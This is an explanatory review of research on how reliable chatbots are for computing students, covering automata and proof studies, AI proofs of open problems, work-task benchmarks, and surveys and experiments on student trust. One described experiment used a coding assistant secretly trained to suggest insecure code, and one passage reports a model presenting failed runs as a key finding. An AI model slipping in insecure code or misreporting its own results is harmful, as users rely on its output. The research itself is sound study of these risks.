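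The problems built from random automata are difficult in another way. One of them is

b\*a(a+ba)\*bb(a+b)\* + b\*bb\*a(a+b)\*

This complicated-looking expression describes just two kinds of string: those that start with b and contain an a, and those that start with a and contain bb. Five states are enough to recognize them, fewer than the textbook exercise about the third-to-last symbol requires. Most of the difficulty is in simplifying the expression, which textbook problems such as "ends with ab" do not require.

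A fair test of memorization would therefore match new and published problems for size and nesting. Shelat and colleagues rated 41 of the new problems easy, 65 medium and 74 hard, but they report the direct-prompt scores only for all 180 together. GPT-5.1's score of 21% would be strong evidence of memorization if the model did badly at every level, but not if it solved most of the easy problems and almost none of the others.

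Some of the handwritten problems are also ambiguous. One describes fruit syrups that combine into sweet, sour and mild flavours, and requires an automaton that accepts the strings making up "a particular flavor". It does not specify which flavour, or whether the order of the syrups matters.

The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of problems. For example, 84.2% of 90 problems is 75.8. Some problems may be missing from the totals, but a few missing problems could not explain a drop of 30 to 64 points.

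### How much room the models had to reason

The direct prompt told the models to output only the finished automaton. The step-by-step prompts told them to think internally but not to write down their reasoning. A language model without a separate reasoning mode reasons mainly by producing text, so a ban on written reasoning leaves it almost no way to work through the problem. Shelat and colleagues did not turn on any such mode, and they capped answers at 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words.

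Grok's score fell the least on new problems, and Grok was the only one of the three models tested in a version with "reasoning" in its name. That fits the idea that the test conditions held the other two back, although the models differ in many other ways. Gemini's score rose from 29% to 54% with prompts for four standard construction methods, which also suggests that its direct-prompt score understated its ability. Some of that gain may come from having four attempts.

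The study is good evidence that a chatbot can state every definition in a topic correctly and still fail to apply them. It is much weaker evidence of how often a current chatbot, allowed to show its working, would give a student a wrong answer.

### The effect of hints

When a model answered the direct prompt incorrectly, Shelat and colleagues gave it up to three hints. The first listed strings that the automaton classified incorrectly. The second identified which part of the reasoning was wrong, such as the reading of the expression or the transitions between states. The third described the exact error.

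The first hint fixed 57% to 85% of the wrong answers to easy problems, depending on the model, and the later hints fixed the rest. After all three hints, 20% to 38% of the wrong answers to medium problems and 39% to 54% of those to hard problems were still wrong. Shelat and colleagues take this to mean that the models could correct shallow mistakes but not automata with deeper flaws.

This test has a problem too, because each request went to the model without the earlier conversation, and the printed hints do not include the rejected automaton. The model therefore had to correct "the DFA you previously constructed" without having that DFA in its input. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer stays in the conversation, so a student who offered the same hints might get a better correction.

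A student can also produce the first kind of hint without knowing the answer. A short program can run the chatbot's automaton on all 127 strings of up to six a's and b's, including the empty string, and compare the results with the rule in the assignment. This check would have exposed all three wrong automata for the second language. It could miss an error that appears only in longer strings, so Shelat and colleagues added 2,000 random strings of up to 15 symbols.

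Building an automaton is an analytical task whose result students can test quickly, so a chatbot's mistakes need not go unnoticed for long. Reading the chatbot's explanation is a poor substitute for testing the automaton. One model correctly described a language as strings ending in ab, then gave an automaton for strings ending in ba.

### A solved and an unsolved problem in graph theory

Proofs have no such test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory*, a paper for computing teachers, Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga (2026) examined how ChatGPT 5.1 handled two proof problems, using the web version that students use.

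A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. A graph with m edges is graceful if its vertices can be labelled with different whole numbers from 0 to m so that the differences along the edges are 1, 2, …, m, each occurring once. A path of three vertices labelled 0, 2, 1 is graceful, since the differences are 2 and 1. The line graph of a graph has one vertex for each original edge, and joins two vertices when the corresponding edges share a vertex.

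The solved problem is whether the line graph of a non-graceful graph must be graceful. It need not be, and a ring of five vertices is a counterexample. The rises and falls in the labels around the ring must cancel, so the differences between neighbouring labels add up to an even number. A graceful labelling would need differences adding up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, which is odd. The line graph of this ring is another ring of five, so it is not graceful either.

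The problem Kulkarni and colleagues describe as open is the reverse, whether a graph with a graceful line graph must be graceful.

They gave ChatGPT eight prompts on each problem, from restating the question to writing, criticizing and revising a proof. They also gave it a survey of graph labelling and a paper on graceful line graphs. For the solved problem, ChatGPT found a counterexample and wrote a proof that an expert judged correct, even though a prompt had called the problem "unsolved". For the other problem, it suggested sensible approaches and made partial progress, then acknowledged that it had not found a proof. The expert found no invented theorems in either conversation, but the prompts had told ChatGPT not to invent any.

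The most useful part of this result for students is that the chatbot reported its failure, because they can judge much more easily how far to trust a chatbot that reports when it cannot solve a problem. But the result comes from one conversation about one open problem, with instructions that encouraged caution. A year earlier, in the British mathematics exams, GPT-4o had given a confident "proof" of a false statement about matrices.

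Kulkarni and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models can organize existing knowledge but cannot do the critical thinking that new mathematics requires. Two problems cannot support this conclusion. The solved problem has a very short answer, so the two differ in difficulty as well as novelty, as did the problems in the automata study. ChatGPT's failure to solve an open problem also does not distinguish it from nearly every mathematician.

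A weakness of the open problem, as Kulkarni and colleagues state it, is that it does not require the graph to be connected. Without that requirement, a small example settles it. A graph made of a triangle and a separate edge has four edges and five vertices, so a graceful labelling would have to use all the numbers from 0 to 4, and 0 and 4 would have to share an edge to give the difference 4.

- If the separate edge joins 0 and 4, the triangle has 1, 2 and 3, and the difference 1 occurs twice.
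- If 0 and 4 are in the triangle with 2, the difference 2 occurs twice.
- If 0 and 4 are in the triangle with 1 or 3, the triangle already has a difference of 1, and the separate edge joins two consecutive numbers, which gives another.

The graph is therefore not graceful. Its line graph, a triangle and a single point, is graceful because the triangle can be labelled 0, 1 and 3 and the point 2. Kulkarni and colleagues probably meant connected graphs, so this disconnected example does not settle their question. Even so, they report that ChatGPT 5.1 did not search for counterexamples, and trying small graphs is usually one of the first steps on a question like this. That is a fair criticism of its work on this problem, but not evidence of a limit on language models in general.

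### AI proofs of open problems

Within a year, AI systems had proved major open problems. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and by the next day had it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

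The second result concerns matrix multiplication, a standard topic in algorithms courses. The usual method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and that later work lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI released a proof on October 2 that it is at most 9/4, and a proof on November 24 that it cannot be lower. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about 4.8 for very large matrices, compared with 8 for the usual method.

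Maier credits Rafael Pass with a later, independent constructive proof of the upper bound, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam with extending the bound to every algebraic field. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other researchers.

The proof of the lower bound is hard to describe as a rearrangement of known arguments. It assumes that a faster algorithm exists, then uses that algorithm to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would make the networks smaller than a proven limit allows, which is a contradiction. Kulkarni and colleagues' claim that language models cannot produce new mathematical insight is therefore false, even if it was accurate for ChatGPT 5.1.

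Their advice to check a chatbot's proofs still holds. Students need to know how often a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a list of solved problems doesn't include the number of failed attempts. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts from its own collection in October after someone found a sign error. None of the three had been checked in Lean. Most proofs that students get from a chatbot haven't been either, although some courses use languages such as Dafny, which checks proofs that programs are correct.

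A smaller consequence is that students of algorithms may get an outdated answer. A chatbot trained before October 2026, without web access, will probably give the best known exponent as about 2.37 and add that the true value may be 2. Both statements were reasonable when the training text was written, so the answer would not look wrong.

### When the computer checks the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the student intended. Suppose a student wants to prove that a sorting function works and specifies only that its output is in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so a checker would accept a proof of it.

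Writing a correct formal statement is also hard for models, at least for research theorems. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 143 theorems from recent papers at leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had eight attempts to translate each theorem from English into Lean, and it produced an equivalent statement for 16 of them (11%). It proved 41 (29%) when given the correct Lean statement.

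The first figure may be too low. The test counts a translation as correct only if an automatic search can prove it equivalent to the reference version, so a correct translation in an unusual form could fail. The test also uses research theorems whose reference proofs average almost 1,900 lines, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would handle a second-year assignment.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to help write the benchmark's reference proofs. The model had the original papers and worked through each proof in small steps, and experts checked and corrected the results. Together they completed all 143 proofs. In the test, without the papers or the experts, the same model proved 38. A chatbot's success on a hard proof can depend heavily on how much of the argument someone else supplies, and a student who cannot judge the steps can contribute less than those experts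 did.

Wang and colleagues also had models propose and prove new theorems. Of 64 proposals, only six passed both expert review and proof checking. Most of the rejected ones had little novelty, a flaw that proof checkers cannot detect.

### Work that requires specialist judgement

The strongest models in late 2026 still fell short on software designs, experiments and reports, which often lack the definite standard of correctness that proofs have. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

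*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% of the required standard. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The tasks exclude basic chart-making, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

One failure resembles what could happen in a student project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion was wrong, but the program had run and the numbers were real, so a student who did not know how such limits work would have little reason to question it.

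Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a chatbot to review its own design is a weak check.

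These tasks come from one organization, Epoch. A report that it would send back to its staff for revision could earn a good mark in an undergraduate course. The test is therefore more useful for showing which kinds of work the models do worst than for predicting marks.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis found much lower scores when it tested models on specialist tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). The best model scored 12%. The researchers designed the benchmark to be at the limit of what models can do, so a low score was partly the aim.

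By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can check, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch's tasks required the model to decide what mattered, and a model can be unreliable at that even if it is nearly perfect on problems with checkable answers.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a later round of the SemiAnalysis test, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. These results do not fit the older belief that AI is good at code and weak at mathematics either. Large software projects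 have much in common with the open-ended work in Epoch's test, so "coding" is too broad a category for deciding how far to trust a chatbot.

### The strongest models and the ones students use

Most of these late-2026 results come from models that cost money to use heavily. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges developers $40 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 writes. At that price, a 5,000-token answer costs 20 cents, and a 200,000-token attempt at a hard problem costs $8. Mowshowitz adds that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

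The choice of model made a large difference on Wang and colleagues' research theorems, as it did on the quantum computing exam in Texas. Claude Opus 5 proved 41 of the 143 theorems, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, proved 11. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 38, and Luna, the smallest version of the same model, proved 20.

Students who read that AI has settled a famous problem in algorithms may expect too much from the free chatbot on their phone. Others may trust a current chatbot too little because they saw a much weaker free one fail on an automaton problem in 2025.

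## Surveys of how far students trust chatbots, and for which tasks

Most evidence about students' trust in chatbots comes from questionnaires. Students usually report moderate trust or scepticism, even when they use chatbots every week. Their answers depend on the wording of the question and on the task, so the share of students who "trust AI" is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Trust in chatbots generally

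In 2023, Amoozadeh and colleagues ran the first survey to use the six trust items with computing students, questioning 253 students at the University of Houston and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. About 47% expressed trust in generative AI, 36% were neutral and 16% expressed distrust, and the average score was 3.07 out of 5. Of the 216 who had used the tools, 103 disagreed with the statement that they believe output even when they are not certain it is correct, and 45 agreed. ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the students were giving their first impressions of much weaker tools than today's.

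In autumn 2025, Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) gave an Arabic version of the survey to computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Of the 202 students with valid responses, 198 (98%) had used AI tools. Mean trust among these users was 3.11. Of the same group, 49.5% disagreed with the statement that they believe output when uncertain, compared with 48% in 2023.

Chatbots improved enormously between the two surveys, but the results don't show whether students' trust kept up. The surveys covered different students in different countries, and nobody knows how students in Jordan would have answered in 2023.

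Alkhamees and colleagues call the students' attitude "healthy skepticism", but the survey did not measure how often the chatbots were right about the students' work, so some of it may have been undertrust.

The level of trust reported also depends on which survey item is cited. Of the 198 student users, 84 (42%) disagreed that they trust the system's output, but the same number agreed that they trust the system overall.

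Two other surveys used different questions. *It Helps with Crap Lecturers and Their Low Effort* (Bikanga Ada, 2024) surveyed 335 computing students at the University of Glasgow in December 2023. *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (Graßl, 2026) surveyed 84 German school students aged 16 to 19 at software workshops in summer 2025. The percentages in the table don't all add up to 100.

| Survey | Date | What students judged | Trust | Neutral | Distrust |
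|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoozadeh and colleagues | 2023 | Generative AI | 47 | 36 | 16 |
| Bikanga Ada | December 2023 | ChatGPT's information | 15 | 28 | 57 |
| Graßl | Summer 2025 | AI-generated solutions | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Alkhamees and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | The system's output | 29 | 29 | 42 |
| Alkhamees and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | The system overall | 42 | 32 | 26 |

About 64% of the Glasgow students said ChatGPT was effective in helping them understand complex topics, while 57% did not trust the information it gave them. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the students must have held both views. Holding both is reasonable for a student who starts with ChatGPT's explanation and then checks it against the lecture notes.

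Two hundred Glasgow students gave an example of something ChatGPT had helped them understand. About 35% of the examples concerned programming, 30% algorithms and machine learning, and 20% mathematics and data science, so students were already using ChatGPT for analytical subjects in 2023. Students were more divided over whether it made them more confident on complex assignments, with 41% saying it did and 36% disagreeing. Students can feel confident or find an explanation helpful even when the explanation is wrong.

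In the German survey, 78% of the students used AI to create code and 62% to find errors in code. The trust question did not distinguish between these uses, so it can't show whether students trusted AI more for one than for the other.

### Trust for particular tasks

In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for each of 11 tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

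| Task | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 |
| Explaining | 3.02 |
| Coding | 3.01 |
| Editing | 2.94 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 |
| Writing | 2.79 |
| Translating | 2.73 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 |

Students trusted ChatGPT about half a point more for coding than for problem-solving, a statistically significant difference. This is the most direct survey evidence that students distinguish routine programming from analytical work, but the categories are broad. "Coding" covers a five-line function as well as a large application, and "problem-solving" could mean a proof, a design decision or something unrelated to computing.

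Students in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey trusted ChatGPT about equally for coding and for explaining, with means of 3.01 and 3.02 and no significant difference (p = 0.857). This contradicts Bouyzourn and Birch's own statement that students trusted it significantly more for coding. Explaining an algorithm is often analytical work, so the students' trust does not split clearly between coding and other tasks.

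All the students were asked to rate their trust in ChatGPT for coding, although only about two-thirds had used it for that. A third of the sample studied subjects other than computer science. Computer science students did not differ significantly from the others in their trust for coding or problem-solving, but they trusted ChatGPT more than the others did for editing and writing.

Students also rated their overall trust in ChatGPT, at about 3.2 on average, which was higher than for any single task. When asked about ChatGPT in general, they may have thought of the tasks they use it for and not the ones they avoid using it for. The scales for the two questions were also labelled differently, which may explain some of the gap.

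Students' overall trust in chatbots was almost uncorrelated with their trust in them for coding (0.09) and only weakly correlated with their trust in them for problem-solving (0.24). A general trust score, like the one from the six-item survey, is therefore a poor guide to whether a student trusts a chatbot with a particular assignment.

The highest correlation, 0.31, was between overall trust and trust in ChatGPT to find sources, but students gave finding sources the lowest trust rating of all 11 tasks. The correlation therefore shows only that students with more overall trust tended to distrust the references somewhat less. Bouyzourn and Birch instead take it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, because ChatGPT was known to invent references.

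### Debugging, long code and finding information

Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four students, whom they gave pseudonyms. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, trusted ChatGPT for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". In other words, he could quickly test the result, so he did not need to trust ChatGPT much.

This reasoning works when the test covers everything that could go wrong. Suppose a program that averages students' marks crashes when a student has no marks yet. A chatbot might fix it by returning zero for an empty list. By Tom's rule, the fix would be a success because the crash is gone, but the program now reports an average of zero for a student who has taken no exams.

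Tom did not trust ChatGPT to write more than 30 to 40 lines of code, because it lost track of the task. That limit may have been sensible for the version he used, but it would be far too low for the free chatbots that wrote near-perfect programs for the Tartu programming tests. A student who learns such a limit from experience has to keep testing it as the tools improve, or a limit that was once right will leave the student trusting them too little.

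Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, trusted ChatGPT to summarise, check grammar and give simple definitions, but not to retrieve specialised information. Ishaan had trusted it for this too at first, but then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. An invented reference is easier to detect, once someone looks it up, than a subtle mistake in a proof, so students may learn from experience to distrust a chatbot's references long before they learn to distrust its proofs.

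Security students showed a similar division within a single task, trusting AI-generated code more to work correctly than to be secure. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 61 undergraduates in the United States. When asked about the code working correctly, 39% trusted it and 39% distrusted it. For security, 18% trusted it and 51% distrusted it. Running a program can show that it works, but usually not that it is safe from attack.

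Five of these students volunteered that they trusted AI more for simple problems than for complex ones. Few surveys include a direct question about this. Amoozadeh and colleagues added a question on task complexity to the Kanpur questionnaire, but their paper does not report the answers.

A 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked professional developers how well AI tools handle complex tasks. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 4.4% answered very well, while about 40% rated the tools poor or very poor. Students may not agree, since developers can compare the tools with years of their own work.

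### A coding contest and a digital-health contest

Alkhamees and colleagues tried to compare simple and complex work by describing two imaginary hackathons (short programming contests). One involved a relatively simple programming task, and the other a more complex digital-health task with more at stake. For each contest, students ranked six sources of code from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Source of code | Coding contest | Health contest | Change |
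|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own earlier code | 2.25 | 2.62 | 0.37 worse |
| AI tools | 3.01 | 3.25 | 0.24 worse |
| A teammate's code | 3.38 | 3.56 | 0.18 worse |
| An expert developer's code | 3.85 | 2.92 | 0.93 better |
| Code from the internet | 3.93 | 4.11 | 0.18 worse |
| Writing from scratch | 4.58 | 4.54 | 0.04 better |

AI tools fell from second place to third, and expert code rose from fourth to second. Alkhamees and colleagues conclude that students prefer AI for simpler tasks and seek expert guidance for complex ones with higher stakes. The numbers support the conclusion about experts much better than the one about AI.

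Rankings are relative, so one source can rise only if others fall. Each student's six ranks always add up to 21. Suppose a student ranks their own code first, AI second, a teammate's code third and an expert's fourth. If the student moves the expert to first place for the health contest, AI drops to third, even if the student trusts it as much as before.

The expert's average gain of 0.93 had to come from the other five sources, each of which would have lost 0.19 if the loss were shared equally. AI lost 0.24, only slightly more, and students' own code lost 0.37. The simpler interpretation is that students wanted an expert for the health contest. If AI's loss meant that students trust it less on complex work, the loss for their own code would mean that their trust in themselves fell even more. Separate trust ratings for each source would show whether students had also become more doubtful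 about AI.

The ranks may not measure trust in the code's quality. In the simple contest, students ranked an expert's code below a teammate's, although few would expect a fellow student to write better code than an expert. The students may instead have considered which code would be easiest to understand and adapt, or whether using an expert's work would be fair in a contest.

The health contest made the task more complex, the subject medical, and mistakes more serious all at once, so even a clear fall in AI's rank would not show that complexity caused it. A difficult puzzle with no practical consequences would change complexity alone. A short program that converts a drug dose would involve medicine and high stakes but very little complexity. Students might use AI for the puzzle and refuse to use it for the dose program, which would be the reverse of preferring AI for simple tasks.

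The choice in the survey was also hypothetical, so students could pick an expert's code without having to find an expert, wait for an answer or pay for one. Even the graduate student who turned to AI at two in the morning, despite calling it terrible at maths, might well have put an expert first in such a survey.

### Differences between groups

The gap in trust between men and women varies from place to place. In Houston, women who used generative AI trusted it more than men did (3.31 versus 3.07), but the whole Houston sample included only 27 women. There was no such difference in Kanpur. In Saudi Arabia, Alkhamees and colleagues found that men trusted it more, by a much larger margin (3.42 versus 2.54). They found no significant gap in Kuwait or Jordan, and Bikanga Ada found none in Glasgow.

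In Germany, none of the girls agreed that AI-generated solutions are trustworthy, compared with 32% of the boys. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), but the test could easily have missed a real difference because the sample was small. The effect sizes that Graßl reports imply that only about 59 of the 84 students were included, and the percentages suggest that about a dozen of those were girls.

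Alkhamees and colleagues suggest that the Saudi gap arises because the two Saudi universities usually teach men and women separately. This is possible, but the countries differ in many other ways. The courses differed too, with the Saudi students in programming and data structures classes and some of the Jordanians studying machine learning and AI. In addition, 34% of Saudi women were sure they could complete programming assignments by themselves, compared with 69% of Saudi men. A comparison of four universities can't separate these explanations.

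The gap between men and women also explains the apparent difference between countries. Saudi students had the lowest average trust, 2.93, compared with 3.20 in Kuwait and 3.24 in Jordan. But Saudi men scored slightly higher than men in either of the other countries, so this survey is not good evidence that Saudi students are generally distrustful.

The evidence that language fluency can predict trust is weaker than Alkhamees and colleagues suggest in their abstract. The main correlation they describe, −0.37, is between difficulty with English and confidence, and it appeared only in Saudi Arabia. Students who struggle with English may still have good reason to trust chatbots less. The paper cites an earlier study by Prather and colleagues in which Arabic speakers succeeded in generating code only 27% of the time, the lowest rate of the language groups tested.

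Results for students whose parents did not attend university are also inconsistent. In Jordan, these students trusted AI output more than others did (3.30 versus 2.75, p = 0.043). But comparing the two groups on six items in three countries takes 18 tests, and about one in 20 tests will reach p < 0.05 by chance. A single result just below that threshold is weak evidence, especially since the difference did not appear in Saudi Arabia or Kuwait.

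More advanced students do not consistently trust chatbots less. In Houston, trust averaged 3.23 among students in a second programming course and 2.95 among those in an operating systems course, usually taken at least a year later. Shah and colleagues, who later surveyed Copilot users repeatedly, cite this difference as a reason to worry about beginners' trust. But in Glasgow, postgraduates trusted ChatGPT more than undergraduates did. Some of those postgraduates had no previous computing degree, so a higher level of study did not necessarily mean more programming experience. In the combined Houston and Kanpur data, years of programming experience did not correlate with trust.

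A Dutch survey of 410 computing students at 23 institutions, *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer difference between schools and higher education. About 41% of the high-school students trusted AI output, compared with 17% at vocational colleges and 19% at research universities. The German school students were less trusting than the Dutch ones, but the surveys used different questions, and the Germans were volunteers at programming workshops.

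Students' trust in chatbots may be more closely related to how often they use them than to who they are. In Edinburgh, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaged 3.43 for overall trust, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Good experiences may build trust, but students who already trust the tool may choose to use it more. Students who said they understood how language models work reported slightly less trust than those who did not, 3.06 compared with 3.35. These figures compare different students at one time, so they don't show how a student's trust would change after a course on language models or another month of use.

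### What students report and what they do

Many students use chatbots without saying that they trust them. Of the 121 university students in the Dutch survey, 60 generated code with AI at least weekly, but only 23 agreed that they trusted its output. At least 37 students (31% of the sample) therefore used AI-generated code weekly without saying they trusted it. A trust rating does not show whether these students checked the code carefully or submitted it unchecked.

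Self-reports of checking can also be unreliable. In the German survey, 86% of students said they check code for defects, but 21% also said they use code they do not fully understand. Graßl warns that students may overstate their critical thinking and understate risky habits. Some may disagree with the survey item about believing a chatbot without evidence because they know that agreeing would sound foolish. Anonymity reduces the pressure to look careful, but students can still be wrong about their own habits.

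Surveys also leave out students who don't respond. Kanpur's questionnaire went to a mailing list of more than 6,000 students during the summer, and fewer than 2% responded. In Glasgow, 335 of 889 students completed the survey. Students who avoid AI because they distrust it may ignore a survey about it, as may students who rely on it in ways their university forbids.

Park and colleagues directly tested whether stated distrust led to caution. After asking the 61 security students for their opinions, they gave the students two programming tasks and a coding assistant they had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The students could reject or change its suggestions, and the instructions did not mention security.

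In the first task, students had to encrypt and decrypt data. The assistant suggested a method called ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. The program still runs normally and decrypts the data correctly. Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure version, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code.

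The second task was to write a function that runs Linux commands. The assistant's code could let an attacker add their own commands if the program accepted outside input. This time 60 of the 61 students submitted the insecure code.

These results show that a student can express distrust of a certain kind of answer in a survey and then accept an answer of that kind. Because the researchers rigged the assistant, the results do not show how often an ordinary chatbot writes insecure code. They also do not show that the students would have missed the flaws if asked to look for them.

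All three students who avoided the flaw in the first task had expressed distrust, and Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism is a crucial first step towards safer behaviour. With only three such students, this could easily be a coincidence. If distrust made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the 31 distrustful students, out of 61 in total, is about one in eight (31/61 × 30/60 × 29/59). Two of the three avoided the flaw by asking the assistant for a secure encryption mode by name, which requires knowledge of encryption as well as doubts about AI.

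## How students use and check chatbot answers in practice

In Park and colleagues' study, security students' stated distrust made little difference to which chatbot answers they accepted, but a larger experiment found a link between trust and behaviour. The link is weak, partly because the same student behaves differently from one request to the next and partly because many students check code only by running it.

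### Accepting good and bad advice

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, tested 432 undergraduates from computing-related courses at the University of Florida. Each student predicted the output of 14 short pieces of Python code. For every problem, a chatbot recommended an answer and explained its reasoning. Eight of the recommendations were correct, and six were deliberately wrong, with logical errors such as an incorrect loop condition or syntax mistakes such as a missing parenthesis.

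The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, so all the students saw the same ones, in random order. Students could also ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered. After the task, they rated their trust in the chatbot by scoring four statements from 1 to 7.

Each student's appropriate reliance score was the share of the 14 problems on which they accepted a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Unlike the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, this score does not use an initial answer given without the chatbot. A student who already knew the right answer therefore counts as having accepted the chatbot's advice.

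Students scored 61.8% on average, only slightly above the 57.1% they would have scored by accepting all 14 recommendations. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and students accepted these 86% of the time. They rejected correct recommendations only 2% of the time.

Students who reported more trust tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.42. For each extra point of trust, students scored 3.65 percentage points lower on average, or about half a problem out of 14. Trust accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores.

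The decline was steepest between low and moderate trust and levelled off at high trust. It never reversed, so there was no sign that a middle level of trust was ideal. Pitts and colleagues suggest that students' trust worked mainly as a general tendency to accept the chatbot's answers.

A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that scores had almost no room to fall further. If trust is measured from its average in the fitted curve, as the curve's reported shape implies, the predicted scores are about 70% at a trust rating of 3, 61% at 5 and 57% at 7. Accepting all the chatbot's advice would also give a score of 57%, and students could score lower only by rejecting correct advice, which they rarely did.

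It is also unclear whether the trust or the behaviour came first. Students rated their trust after the task, and anyone who had noticed the chatbot misreading a loop had good reason to rate it lower. Some of the correlation may therefore come from careful checking that reduced trust. Having students rate their trust before the first problem would help to show which came first.

Two of the four student characteristics that Pitts and colleagues tested changed the relationship between trust and scores. One was AI literacy, meaning how well students said they understood AI and its limits, and the other was need for cognition, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Among students with low trust, those who rated themselves higher on either characteristic had higher predicted scores, but this advantage disappeared as trust rose. An increase of one standard deviation in trust (1.23 points) went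 with a drop in score of 3.6 percentage points for students with low AI literacy and 5.7 for those with high AI literacy.

Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students may stop checking a system's answers once they trust it. It is also possible that students who understood AI better lowered their trust more when they noticed mistakes. Neither result is very secure, because the p-values were 0.014 and 0.040, and a standard correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125.

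Confidence in programming and self-rated programming knowledge did not significantly change the relationship, and neither noticeably correlated with appropriate reliance. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher were no better at rejecting wrong advice about short Python programs.

The chatbot in this experiment was wrong on 43% of the problems. Current chatbots are wrong far less often about short pieces of Python, so a student who always accepts their answers will usually do well. Students may have brought that habit with them from ordinary use. They missed most of the errors in the experiment, but it does not show how often they lose marks through this habit. They would lose more on analytical work, where chatbots can be wrong much more often.

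Students' confidence in themselves may also matter, because rejecting a chatbot's answer usually means preferring their own. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked researchers who write code to each describe one task they had used AI for. Those with less than about four years of programming experience were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own, while those with more experience were more confident in their own. Confidence in the AI was about the same at every level of experience, so the difference came from the more experienced programmers' greater confidence in themselves.

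Many undergraduates have less than four years of experience. If they resemble these researchers, they will often see the chatbot as the better programmer. They may be right, but this view will make it hard for them to justify rejecting its answers.

### Doubting the physics but keeping the code

In ordinary coursework, nobody has checked the chatbot's answers in advance. For *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026) interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo in autumn 2024. The students had just finished a "computational essay", a report that combines text, equations and code to investigate a problem in electromagnetism. They worked alone or in pairs and chose their own problems, and the course encouraged them to use AI. The essay was compulsory but did not count towards the final grade.

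Twelve of the 13 groups used AI. All 12 used GPT-4o, and some also used other tools. They used AI mainly to write and debug code, most often to debug. Twelve of the 19 students took substantial shortcuts when debugging, such as pasting a whole program into ChatGPT and asking for a fix.

The students trusted AI more for programming than for physics. They checked its factual claims against textbooks, teachers or good online sources, and they were wary of using it for theory and equations. This was probably sensible for a 2024 model. Even so, several students submitted code or models they did not understand.

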